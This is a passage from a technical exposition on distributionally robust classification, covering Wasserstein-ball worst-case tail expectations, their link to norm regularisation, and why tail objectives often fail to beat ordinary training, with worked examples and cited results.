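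KL's restriction to seen inputs is most awkward for rare events. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) objects that most possible rare events have probably never occurred in the data, and a KL ball gives zero probability to any that haven't. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares the Wasserstein ball numerically with one based on Burg entropy, which is the KL divergence with its arguments reversed. With radii meant to cover the true distribution at least 95% of the time, the Burg worst case breaks into disconnected pieces, while the Wasserstein one looks more realistic. This is a judgement by eye on particular examples, so it is weaker than the argument about rare events.

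The reweighting sets handle the third change better. The subgroup's growth has a KL divergence of 0.14 however far the subgroup lies from everyone else. But its order-1 distance is 1.8, and a ball of that radius would also let every input move by 1.8 units. The tail expectation accounts for this kind of change, because at α = 0.1 its cap on the weights lets any subgroup grow tenfold, even with ε = 0. The worst-case CTE allows both kinds of change, first movement and then reweighting. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* also combines the two, but in the definition of the distance.

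### Close, far and plausible

The distributions in the ball are "plausible" only in the sense that they are close to the sample under the chosen norm, order and penalty for changing a label. The definition does not assign them probabilities.

Pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. For example, a handwritten 8 might be stored as a grid of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. A greyer background that changes 700 pixels by 0.3 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 7.9, and the digit is still an 8. Erasing 30 pixels of ink moves the image by at most 5.5 and can turn the 8 into a 3. With fixed labels, a ball large enough to allow the greyer image also allows pictures of a 3 labelled 8, and training then penalises the classifier for labelling them 3. A better cost function could help. The theory that Kuhn and colleagues survey accepts almost any non-negative cost that is zero when mass does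 not move. One could therefore assign a low cost to background changes and a high cost to stroke changes, but this requires knowing in advance which changes preserve the meaning.

A new class is a harder case. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs, and 0.2% of future scans show a third condition, 50 units away from anything in the sample. The order-1 distance for the inputs is 0.1, so the order-1 ball with ε = 0.1 contains distributions that include such scans. The order-2 distance is 2.2. But with fixed labels, each of those scans is still labeled "pneumonia" or "healthy", so the ball doesn't account for the fact that both labels are wrong. A finite κ helps only if the list of labels already includes the third condition.

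Some distributions in a Wasserstein ball are implausible. A sensor that drifts by 0.1 usually drifts in the same direction for everyone, which lowers the margins of one class and raises those of the other. The order-∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains this drift, but it also contains a distribution in which all +1 and −1 cases move towards the boundary from opposite sides, which would require the sensor's error to depend on the diagnosis. The worst case over the ball is therefore a valid upper limit on the damage from a drift of 0.1, but it may be far above the damage any real sensor would cause.

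## Minimising the worst-case tail expectation

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so finding the largest CTE among them looks difficult. For a linear classifier with hinge loss the answer fits on one line, provided that p = 1, labels can't change and inputs can take any value:

$$\sup_{Q:\ W_1(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CTE}_\alpha^{Q}[\ell]\;=\;\mathrm{CTE}_\alpha[\ell]+\frac{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*}{\alpha}.$$

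The CTE on the right is the ordinary CTE of the training sample. Wu and colleagues prove this formula for the negative signed margin, and nearly the same argument works for the hinge loss.

### From a worst case to a norm

The derivation starts by writing the CTE as a minimum over the threshold t, which turns the worst case into

$$\sup_{Q}\ \min_{t}\ \Big\{t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\ell-t)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

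Here t adapts to each Q. If we swap the two operations, a single t has to serve against every Q, which can only raise the value or leave it alone. In this problem it leaves it alone. The expression is convex in t and linear in Q, and the ball is convex, because a mixture of two distributions in the ball is also in the ball. The useful values of t also lie in a bounded interval, since the VaR of a non-negative loss is never below zero or above the mean loss divided by α. A minimax theorem then gives equality. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, makes the same exchange for general loss distributions, and Wu and colleagues prove it for a range of loss functions. After the swap, the supremum applies to an ordinary average:

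$$\min_{t}\ \Big\{t+\frac1\alpha\,\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\ell-t)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Now fix t and write h(x, y) for the excess (ℓ − t)₊ at input x with label y. Duality replaces the limit on total movement by a price λ per unit of distance:

$$\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[h]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \sup_{x}\big[h(x,y_i)-\lambda\|x-x_i\|\big]\Big\}.$$

The adversary chooses a destination for each training point separately, with a penalty of λ per unit of distance. The right side can't be smaller than the left, because the total penalty for any distribution in the ball is at most λε. Huang (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Binary Classifier Under Wasserstein Distance*, proves equality for binary classifiers by treating the destination of each point's mass as the unknown, which makes the problem linear. Al Taha and Bitar (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally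 Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk*, state the order-2 counterpart for the worst-case CTE itself, with squared distances and a squared radius.

The rest depends on slopes. Moving an input by one unit changes its signed margin by at most ‖w‖\*, so it changes the hinge loss, and therefore h, by at most ‖w‖\* too. If λ is at least ‖w‖\*, no move earns more than it costs, and the best choice is to leave every point where it is. If λ is below ‖w‖\*, the adversary can push an input ever further in the direction that lowers its margin and profit without limit, so the bracket is infinite. The minimising price is therefore λ = ‖w‖\*, which gives

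$$\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\ell-t)_+\big]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\ell_i-t)_+\;+\;\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*.$$

Substituting this back and dividing by α adds ε‖w‖\*/α to the training objective. The added term doesn't contain t, so minimising over t still gives the ordinary CTE, and the best threshold is the VaR of the training losses for any radius.

Kuhn and colleagues show that if a loss has a steepest slope of L, its mean differs by at most Lε between two distributions at order-1 distance ε. This upper limit holds whether or not the inputs are bounded, but unbounded inputs make it exact. The formula also holds for the two-class cross-entropy log(1 + e^(−m)), whose slope approaches the same maximum as the margin falls. It fails for the zero-one loss, which has no steepest slope because it jumps at the boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright analyse that case using the distance to misclassification.

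### Where the adversary spends the budget

The factor 1/α also appeared in the distance ε/α, which is how far the adversary can move each case at p = 1 by using the whole budget on the worst fraction α. Moving cases outside the tail does not raise the CTE, so this is the best use of the budget, and it raises the tail average by ε‖w‖\*/α. At α = 0.05, the same ball can raise the CTE 20 times as much as it can raise the mean.

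One worst-case distribution leaves the bulk of the sample in place and replaces each input x_i in the tail by

$$x_i-y_i\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,v,\qquad \|v\|=1,\quad w\cdot v=\|w\|_*.$$

The direction v lowers the signed margin as fast as possible, and it depends on the norm used to measure distance. For the Euclidean norm, v is parallel to w. For the maximum norm, the adversary changes every feature with a non-zero weight by the same amount. For the sum norm, the adversary can put the whole change into the feature with the largest weight. When αN is not a whole number, the adversary splits the point at the edge of the tail.

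In the ten-point example, suppose ‖w‖\* is 2 for classifier C and 1 for classifier D. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, two points each move by 0.25. For C, two losses rise from 0.3 to 0.8, so the worst-case CTE is 0.8. For D, the tail consists of the tenth point and one other. Their losses rise from 1.5 to 1.75 and from 0.1 to 0.35, so the worst-case CTE is their average, 1.05.

Deo shows that for a continuous loss distribution and p > 1 this shift of the tail is the only worst case, but that at p = 1 there can be others. For D, moving only the tenth point by 0.5 raises its loss to 2.0 and gives the same average of 1.05. Moving a tenth of that point's mass by 5 units also gives 1.05. Because different distributions can attain the same worst-case value, there is reason not to read any one of them as a forecast.

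The adversary selects the cases that each classifier handles worst and pushes them in the direction to which that classifier is most sensitive. C and D therefore face different distributions, so the figures of 0.80 and 1.05 don't show how the two would compare on any one future dataset.

### Balls of higher order

Wu and colleagues reduce the problem for general p to one dimension, regardless of the number of features. As Q ranges over the order-p ball of radius ε, the distribution of the signed margin ranges over exactly the order-p ball of radius ε‖w‖\* on the number line.

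Take the linear loss −y w·x, the negative signed margin without its intercept. To raise its CTE by D, the adversary has to move a fraction α of the mass by at least D on average. For p > 1 it is cheapest to move all of that mass by the same distance, at a cost of αD^p. Setting this equal to (ε‖w‖\*)^p and solving for D gives

$$\sup_{Q:\ W_p(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CTE}_\alpha^{Q}[-y\,w\cdot x]=\mathrm{CTE}_\alpha[-y\,w\cdot x]+\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*\,\alpha^{-1/p}.$$

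The multiplier at α = 0.2 is 5 for p = 1, about 2.24 for p = 2 and 1 for p = ∞. (For every finite p it grows without limit as α shrinks, which complicates the choice of the radius.)

For the hinge loss with p > 1, the right side is still an upper bound, and it is exact if at least a fraction α of the training points have a signed margin of 1 or less. Those points are on the sloping part of the loss, so any reduction in their margin raises it. Points with larger margins have zero loss and must move some distance before it begins to rise. An average includes all of these points, while a CTE with small α leaves most of them out, which is why averages behave less well here. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a convex loss and p > 1, the worst-case average reduces in general to the plain average plus a multiple of ε‖w‖\* only if the loss is linear or a scaled and shifted absolute value, which excludes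 the hinge loss.

### The training problem

The closed form turns training into a convex program:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{w,\,b,\,t,\,u,\,s}\quad & t+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,u\\
\text{subject to}\quad & s_i\ \ge\ 1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)-t, && i=1,\dots,N,\\
& s_i\ \ge\ 0, && i=1,\dots,N,\\
& t\ \ge\ 0,\qquad \|w\|_*\ \le\ u.
\end{aligned}$$

Each slack variable s_i is the amount by which the i-th loss exceeds the threshold. The constraints only bound s_i from below, so minimising the objective makes it equal to (ℓ_i − t)₊, and likewise makes u equal to ‖w‖\*. Requiring t ≥ 0 is harmless because the hinge loss is never negative. At α = 1 the optimal t can be zero, which reduces the problem to a support vector machine with a penalty on the norm of its weights.

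Everything here is linear except possibly the last constraint. If the maximum norm measures distances between inputs, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Adding a variable a_j ≥ |w_j| for each feature then makes the constraint linear, so the whole problem is a linear program. The problem is also a linear program if the sum norm measures distances, since the constraint then requires every weight to lie between −u and u. The Euclidean norm is its own dual and gives a second-order cone program, in which a linear expression bounds the length of a vector. Standard solvers handle both types of program. With cross-entropy, the problem is still convex but is neither type.

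The choice of norm also affects the resulting classifier. The maximum norm lets all features be off by the same amount at once. Its dual, the sum of absolute weights, is the lasso penalty, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. With the sum norm, each change the adversary makes to a feature adds to the total distance. The penalty then depends only on the largest absolute weight, so it does little to remove features.

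### C and D under four objectives

With α = 0.2 and p = 1, the two classifiers compare as follows.

| Objective | C | D | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.30 | 0.24 | D |
| CTE alone | 0.30 | 0.80 | C |
| Ball alone, ε = 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.29 | D |
| Ball alone, ε = 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.44 | D |
| Both, ε = 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.05 | C |
| Both, ε = 0.2 | 2.30 | 1.80 | D |

ERM chooses D here, and adding only the Wasserstein ball never changes that, because D has both the lower mean loss and the smaller weights. Using the CTE without the ball favours C instead, because of D's tenth point. With both, the values are 0.3 + 10ε for C and 0.8 + 5ε for D. Both equal 1.3 at ε = 0.1, so C is better below that radius and D is better above it.

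The distances to the boundary explain this. C has a margin of 0.7 on every point, but because ‖w‖\* = 2, an input reaches the boundary after moving only 0.35. D's nine good points are 0.9 from the boundary. As inputs move further, C's steep score comes to matter more than D's one bad error.

With ε fixed at 0.08, lowering α changes the better classifier from D to C and then back to D. The worst-case CTE is 0.62 for C and 0.54 for D at α = 0.5, 1.1 and 1.2 at α = 0.2, and 3.5 and 3.1 at α = 0.05. Once α falls below 0.1, the tail fits inside the tenth point and D's ordinary CTE stays at 1.5, but the penalty keeps growing, and C's is twice D's. Because α and ε interact, someone who lowers α to be more cautious about bad cases may get a classifier chosen mostly for its small weights.

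Al Taha and Bitar compare minimising the worst-case mean over a ball with minimising the worst-case CTE on real data, though in forecasting rather than classification. They predicted 24 hourly electricity prices from load forecasts, training on May and June 2013 and testing on July, which they chose because its price spikes were higher than any in the training period. With α = 0.01 and p = 2, minimising the worst-case CTE of the squared error gave a lower CTE on the test month than minimising its worst-case mean, at every radius from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. Both methods improved at first as the radius grew from zero, so the ball helped as well as the tail criterion. The trade-off was slightly worse forecasts on ordinary days. The results are encouraging, but they come from one market and one test month, and the worst 1% of about 60 training days is less than one day.

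### Is it only regularisation?

Penalising the norm of the weights was a standard way to stop a classifier from overfitting long before anyone put a Wasserstein ball around a sample, so one can fairly object that the formula merely rediscovers it. Huang describes an earlier method that supports the objection, the "extreme empirical loss" support vector machine of Asimit and colleagues (2022). It minimises ‖w‖₂ plus a constant c times the CTE of the hinge loss, without any ball. Dividing this objective by c gives the worst-case CTE over an order-1 Euclidean ball of radius α/c, which is 0.005 when c = 10 and α = 0.05, so the method already guards against the distributions in that ball.

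The objection is strongest when the norm is fixed. If training considers only classifiers with ‖w‖\* = 1, the ball adds ε/α to the value of every candidate. This raises the reported worst case, but the chosen classifier is still the one that the CTE alone would choose. For example, if C and D both had ‖w‖\* = 1, C would lead by 0.5 at α = 0.2 for every radius.

Something similar happens to the ν-support vector machine with the constraint ‖w‖\* ≤ 1. The penalty scales with the weights just as the negative margin does. If the best classifier of norm 1 has a negative worst-case CTE, the robust problem therefore returns the same classifier as before. If every classifier of norm 1 has a positive one, it returns no classifier, as the original machine does when ν is too small. There is nothing in between, apart from the tie at exactly zero. (This assumes that the constraint and the ball use the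 same norm. With a Euclidean constraint and a ball based on the maximum norm, the radius does influence the choice.)

Where the formula holds, the objection is correct about the classifier, because anyone who adds a norm penalty to the CTE and tunes its coefficient can get any classifier that the ball produces. Different balls can also give the same coefficient. At α = 0.2, an order-1 ball of radius 0.05 and an order-∞ ball of radius 0.25 both add 0.25‖w‖\* to the CTE of the negative margin, so training with either gives the same weights, even though the two balls allow very different changes to the data.

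The Wasserstein ball makes the penalty and the minimum value interpretable. It determines which norm to penalise, namely the dual of the norm that describes plausible changes to the inputs, and it ties the strength of the penalty to α. Someone who keeps the coefficient of ‖w‖\* at 1 while lowering α from 0.2 to 0.05 has cut the implied order-1 radius from 0.2 to 0.05, probably without noticing. The minimum value is an upper bound on the tail loss for every distribution in the ball, and one can derive a guarantee about errors from it. A penalty chosen by cross-validation has no such interpretation unless one converts it back into a radius.

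### How far the equivalence extends

The link between Wasserstein balls and norm penalties also holds for risk measures other than the CTE. Wu and colleagues credit Wozabal's *Robustifying convex risk measures for linear portfolios* (2014) with an exact version for distortion risk measures, which average the quantiles of a loss with chosen weights. The CTE is the one that gives equal weight to the worst fraction α and none to the rest. Wu and colleagues extend the result to further risk measures, including higher-order relatives of the CTE that penalise a power of the excess over t. They also cover ν-support vector regression, where the multiplier is again α^(−1/p) for every p and the norm includes an extra entry of 1 because the outcome can move along with the inputs.

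For losses that grow faster than linearly, the penalty takes another form. With squared hinge loss and p = 2, the worst-case average is

$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(1-m)_+^2\big]}+\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*\Big)^2,$$

so the penalty goes inside the square. Wu and colleagues show that, among p-th powers of non-negative, convex losses with bounded slope, only four shapes allow a formula of this type in general. Their theorem rules out that particular formula for other losses. It doesn't say that other losses are impossible to train on.

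All of these results assume a linear score, unbounded inputs and fixed labels. Dropping any of the three can change which classifier wins.

**Bounded inputs.** When inputs have a limited range, the supremum in the duality formula covers only possible inputs. It therefore stays finite even when the dual multiplier is below ‖w‖\*, and the worst case may be less than CTE + ε‖w‖\*/α. Suppose no input in the example can move by more than 0.4 without leaving the range. At ε = 0.2 and α = 0.2, the formula's worst case moves two points by one unit each, which is no longer possible. C's losses can rise by at most 0.8, so its worst-case CTE is 1.1 instead of 2.3, while D's is 1.2 instead of 1.8. C is now the better classifier at ε = 0.2 and at any larger radius, but a norm penalty that ignores the input range still favours D.

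**Changeable labels.** Huang derives the worst-case average when changing a label costs a finite κ. The same argument applied to the excess over t gives the worst-case CTE:

$$\min_{t,\ \lambda\ge\|w\|_*}\ t+\frac1\alpha\Big[\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max\big\{(\ell(m_i)-t)_+,\ (\ell(-m_i)-t)_+-\lambda\kappa\big\}\Big].$$

The second entry in the maximum is the excess after a label flip, minus a penalty for the flip. If κ is large, flipping a label never increases the worst case, and the expression reduces to the norm penalty. With κ = 1, C is unaffected, because flipping a label raises its loss by 1.4, while moving the input by one unit raises it by 2. D is more exposed, because flipping the label of one of its nine good points raises the loss by 1.8, from 0.1 to 1.9, while moving the input by one unit raises it by 1. At ε = 0.05 and α = 0.2, D's worst-case CTE rises from 1.05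 to 1.25, and the radius at which D overtakes C rises from 0.1 to 0.18. With label flips allowed, the penalty depends on how confidently the classifier gets each training point right, so it cannot be written as a function of w alone.

The squared error that Al Taha and Bitar use becomes steeper as the error grows, so its worst case over an order-1 ball would be infinite. Over an order-2 ball the worst case is finite, but the optimal dual multiplier depends on the whole sample and has no simple formula in terms of the weights. Their training problem is a semidefinite program, which constrains whole matrices and generally takes more computation to solve than a linear or second-order cone program of similar size.

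For a neural network, the steepest slope of the score replaces ‖w‖\*. The upper bound still holds, because it depends only on that slope. But it may be far from tight, since a network can be almost flat around the data and steep in regions that no training point can reach within the Wasserstein ball. The steepest slope is also hard to compute exactly for large networks. Exchanging the supremum with the minimum over t doesn't require a linear score, so one can still train on the excess over t, but one then has to search for the worst inputs numerically and may miss them.

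## When minimising the tail expectation does not help

In practice, tail objectives have often done worse than ERM in classification, even on the cases they are meant to protect. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that a network trained on the CTE correctly classified 68.2% of its worst-served demographic group, against 68.8% for ERM. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, trained linear classifiers against the worst reweighting in a KL ball, a close relative of the CTE. These classifiers made more errors than ERM on ordinary test data in all twelve comparisons, and in nine of the twelve they also made more errors under the worst shift in class or subclass proportions.

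### The zero-one collapse

Suppose a classifier gets k of N training points wrong. Under the zero-one loss, only these errors matter to the adversary of the dual form, who can give each point a weight of at most 1/(αN). If k ≤ αN, the adversary puts the maximum on every error, for a total of k/(αN). If k > αN, the whole weight fits on errors and the total is 1. With R for the error rate k/N,

$$\mathrm{CTE}_\alpha=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{R}{\alpha}\Big).$$

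The right side never falls as R rises, so the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CTE. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives this proof and adds that the two problems have the same solutions if the lowest achievable error rate is below α. If every classifier has an error rate of α or more, they all have a CTE of 1. At α = 5%, for example, a classifier with a 6% error rate has the same CTE as one with a 60% error rate.

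Hu and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for balls based on f-divergences, the family that includes KL. With a KL radius of 0.5, which they used in their experiments, the adversary can raise an error rate of 10% to about 50%, and 20% to about 66%. Classifiers keep the same ranking until the worst-case error rate reaches 1, which at this radius happens once the ordinary error rate passes 61%. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, extends the collapse to VaR and to the tilted risk, which averages exponentials of the loss.

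### Surrogate losses

Hu and colleagues show that minimising the tail expectation may still not help when a surrogate replaces the zero-one loss, as it does in practice. Their theorem assumes that the true distribution is known, that training can choose any function, and that the loss is a standard one such as the hinge loss or cross-entropy. Under these assumptions, some minimiser of the worst-case loss over the divergence ball predicts the same labels as the classifier with the lowest possible error rate.

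A calculation with cross-entropy and the CTE shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs carry no information and 90% of cases are +1. ERM learns to predict +1 with probability q = 0.9. For α between 0.2 and 1, the tail holds all the −1 cases, each with loss −ln(1 − q), and enough +1 cases, each with loss −ln q, to fill the remaining α − 0.1. Minimising the CTE gives 1 − q = 0.1/α, so q falls to 0.8 at α = 0.5 and to 0.6 at α = 0.25. The classifier becomes less confident but still predicts +1. At α = 0.2 and below, q is one half and the prediction is a tie. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* derives the general pattern, in which the minimiser shifts probability from likely classes to the classes in the tail.

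With the hinge loss the collapse can be exact. Take a threshold t below 1 and write each signed margin as m = (1 − t)m′, which amounts to rescaling w and b. The excess over the threshold is then

$$(1-t-m)_+=(1-t)\,(1-m')_+,$$

which is just a smaller hinge loss. If H is the mean hinge loss at the margins m′, the CTE objective equals t + (1 − t)H/α. Training makes H as small as possible, say H\*, and what remains is linear in t, so the best threshold is either 0 or 1. Thresholds above 1 can't help because the objective is never below t. The lowest achievable CTE is therefore min(1, H\*/α).

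Minimising the CTE returns the ERM classifier if H\* is below α, and weights of zero, which classify nothing, if H\* is above α. The calculation assumes only that training can rescale the scores freely, so it also applies to networks with a linear last layer. The earlier comparisons of C and D held their weights fixed. If training could multiply C's weights by 1/0.7, C's hinge loss would be zero on all ten points, and ERM would select it as well. If the norm of the weights is limited, the CTE solution is a rescaled ERM solution under a looser limit, so α acts only as a second regularisation setting.

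When the set of candidates is small, minimising the CTE can even select a much less accurate classifier. Holland gives an example with two candidates whose scores are opposite. For one choice of his parameters, the first is right on 90% of points with a margin of 2 and wrong on the rest with a margin of −4. The second is wrong on the 90% with a margin of −2 and right on the rest. Under cross-entropy at α = 0.1, the CTE is 4.02 for the first and 2.13 for the second. Minimising the CTE therefore selects the second, even though it is wrong on 90% of points, because its errors are less confident than the first's.

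### Ways around the collapse

Zhai and colleagues avoid this problem with a randomised classifier, which consists of several models and draws one of them for each prediction. The loss on a point is then its probability of error, which can take any value between 0 and 1. In their example, five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four of the five are right on every point. Each model alone has a CTE of 1 at α = 10%. An even mixture of the five has a loss of at most 0.2 on every point, so its CTE is 0.2, while its average accuracy is still 90%. More generally, they prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher zero-one CTE than a deterministic one with the same error rate.

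The example overstates the benefit of randomisation, since a majority vote of the same five models would get every point right. The mixture is more useful when no single model serves everyone. Suppose one model misclassifies the 10% of people in group A, another misclassifies a different 10% in group B, and neither makes other errors. An even mixture gives 20% of people an expected loss of 0.5, so the CTE at α = 10% falls from 1 to 0.5, but the expected number of errors does not change. The CTE improves because we average over the random draw before taking the tail. If we compute it from the errors that actually occur, 10% of cases still have a loss of 1 and the CTE is still 1. Randomising makes sense if the complaint is that the same people always bear the errors, but much less sense if the worry is a fatal misdiagnosis. It also lets people game the system, as with the credit card applicant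 Zhai and colleagues mention, who reapplies until approved.

Zhai and colleagues find the models by boosting, which trains a sequence of models and gives more weight to the points that earlier ones got wrong. They then choose the mixture that minimises the CTE, using held-out data where they have enough. In 2021 they tested this on COMPAS, on CelebA (photographs of celebrities, with blond hair as the label) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), with 50 or 100 models per dataset. They present the tail results as curves, without a table of accuracies. At small α the mixture's CTE was much lower than ERM's, and at large α the two were nearly the same. Training 30 models took three to six times as long as ERM, and accuracy on the majority group fell as the tail improved.

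Hu and colleagues restrict the adversary instead. The collapse depends on an adversary who can collect errors from anywhere in the data, while a real shift is more likely to change the proportions of whole groups. If all points in a known group must receive the same weight, a classifier with a higher ordinary error rate can have a lower worst-case error rate. On the Adult census dataset, ERM had an error rate of 30.4% under the worst shift in class proportions. Training against such shifts reduced this to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error rate from 15.3% to 18.7%. The restricted version beat ERM under the worst shift in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but it requires someone to specify the groups in advance.

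One can also reject the premise that all errors are equally bad. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, compare two classifiers that misclassify the same one of four cases. One gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.8. Their accuracies are equal, but the CTE at α = 0.25, which here equals the cross-entropy on the misclassified case, is 1.20 for the first and 1.61 for the second. The CTE therefore reflects a difference that matters if doctors act on the stated probability.

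### When the training tail is empty

A large network can fit every training point, including the hard ones. The mean loss, the CTE and every other weighted average of the training losses are then all close to zero, which leaves almost no tail loss to reduce. Zhai and colleagues credit this observation to Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who saw it when training on the worst-off of several known groups. With a loss that can reach exactly zero, such as the hinge loss, focusing on the tail stops making a difference even earlier because, as Mulumudi and colleagues note, the CTE equals the mean divided by α once a fraction 1 − α of the losses are zero.

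A tail objective gives hard points more weight during training, but this makes little difference to the final model if it is overparameterised, meaning that it has far more parameters than training points. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that a broad class of methods that repeatedly reweight the training points produce overparameterised models close to the ERM model.

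*Contextures* (2025) explains the result through linear regression with more features than points. Each gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the weight vector, and reweighting the points only changes the combination. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with target values 1 and 2, and training starts from zero. The third weight never moves, so the only reachable vector that fits both points is (1, 2, 0). Weighting the points 99 to 1 changes how fast the first two weights converge, but training still ends at (1, 2, 0).

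Experiments with real networks gave similar results. Holland trained image classifiers on four datasets with the CTE, a divergence ball, the tilted risk and two other criteria. Every method had settings with near-perfect training accuracy, and the test accuracies were essentially the same. The tail fractions with the best validation accuracy were mild, averaging 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.54 on FashionMNIST. Since Holland chose the settings by overall accuracy, the experiments don't test performance on the worst cases. Choosing them by the tail of the zero-one loss wouldn't have fixed this, because of the collapse.

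The usual remedies try to stop the losses in the tail from vanishing. Sagawa and colleagues stress regularisation, which must be strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. Flooding, a more direct method, reverses the gradient whenever the average training loss falls below a chosen floor. Holland proves that, at least for binary classification and in principle, some floor prevents the collapse into the lowest error rate. Flooding keeps the losses positive, but it doesn't by itself direct training towards the worst cases.

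Early stopping has better evidence behind it. In the *DORO* experiments, Zhai and colleagues saved the network repeatedly during training and kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. With this selection, CTE training reached 66.4% on the worst group in CelebA, against 53.9% for ERM, though average accuracy was 82.8% against 95.0%. There was no gain on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, where worst-group accuracy was 63.9% with CTE and 64.6% with ERM. The selection also requires group labels for the validation data. Without them, choosing the version with the lowest validation CTE worked poorly, and *DORO* leaves the problem open.

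The boosting method uses a held-out set to choose its mixture because the network has not driven the losses on that set to zero. But the tail of a held-out set contains few examples. Zhai and colleagues set aside 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, so the worst 1% contains only 50.

### Wrong labels in the tail

The points with the largest losses are often mislabelled. With 1,000 training points, 20 of them mislabelled, and α = 5%, the cap on each point's weight is 1/(0.05 × 1,000) = 0.02. If a good classifier has its largest losses on the mislabelled points, the adversary gives them a combined weight of 0.40, compared with 0.02 under ERM. In general, if a share η of the labels is wrong and those points have the largest losses, they make up a share η/α of the tail, and all of it once α is η or less.

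This can reverse the choice of classifier. Suppose another 30 points are rare but correctly labelled, and compare two classifiers by cross-entropy:

| | Classifier E | Classifier F |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on 950 ordinary points | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Loss on 30 rare points | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Loss on 20 mislabelled points | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| CTE, α = 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| CTE after dropping the worst 2% | 0.26 | 0.36 |

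F's predictions match the wrong labels and are wrong on all the rare points, which a tail objective should protect. Yet the 20 wrong labels are enough to give F the lower CTE. With corrected labels, the CTE would be 0.42 for E and 1.02 for F.

The hinge loss can fail more completely. Suppose all scores have the same size and 3% of the labels are wrong. The mean hinge loss can't go below 0.06, which is more than α = 0.05, so minimising the CTE returns weights of zero.

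Hu and colleagues offer a general explanation of why robust training may not help when the uncertainty set is a divergence ball. For a loss with a well-defined slope and a single real-valued score, every stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which rises faster where the original loss is large and is more sensitive to outliers.

The COMPAS experiments in *DORO* fit this. Zhai and colleagues removed the 1,000 training points, out of 5,049, that ERM fitted worst, and CTE training went from poor and erratic to good and stable. By itself, this is weak evidence that bad data was the problem, because removing hard cases makes any dataset easier. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. ERM did slightly worse, but CTE training became much worse and unstable again. This second test is cleaner, though its noise level is rather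 high.

For each batch of training points, their remedy, also called DORO, drops the share η with the largest losses, computes the CTE of the rest, and takes a gradient step on that. In the table above, dropping 2% makes E the better classifier again. If all 1,000 labels had been right, however, the same rule would have dropped 20 genuine hard cases, because it uses only the losses, and a rare case can have as large a loss as a wrong label. Mulumudi and colleagues' truncation is less severe, because a capped loss still counts up to the cap.

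Zhai and colleagues prove that trimming nearly minimises the CTE on clean data. If the squared loss has a bounded mean, the excess CTE is at most a constant times √η, where the constant depends on α. With bounds on higher moments the rate approaches η, and no method can achieve a better rate. A second theorem limits the mean loss of the worst group when no group is smaller than α. The limit is the larger of three times the trimmed CTE and

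$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}},$$

where σ² bounds the mean squared loss. With σ = 1, α = 0.1 and η = 1%, this is about 3.0, which says nothing about a loss that can't exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.3 takes a noise level of one in 10,000.

In practice trimming helped more than the theorem promises. The worst-group test accuracies were:

| | ERM | CTE | Trimmed CTE |
|---|---|---|---|
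| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The 95% intervals for the CelebA and CivilComments figures extend roughly two to four points on either side, so individual gaps are uncertain, but trimming improved on the plain CTE every time. These results also depend on group labels for validation, including for choosing α and η. On CelebA the best α was about 0.25, although the smallest group is only 0.8% of the data. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adopts the same filter for a Bayesian method, whose aversion to ambiguity also tends to overemphasise outliers.

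### Outliers and the size of the ball

Outliers also increase the radius the ball needs. If a data-entry error puts 1% of the training points 1,000 units from where they belong, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution is about 10. The ball must then have a radius of about 10 to contain the true distribution, and a ball that large also lets every point move by 10.

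Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, change the distance to avoid this. Theirs ignores the share η of the mass that is most expensive to move and measures the Wasserstein distance for the rest. They also require the distributions in the ball to satisfy a limit on their moments, for instance on their covariance. If the data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the average loss of the resulting classifier on clean data exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

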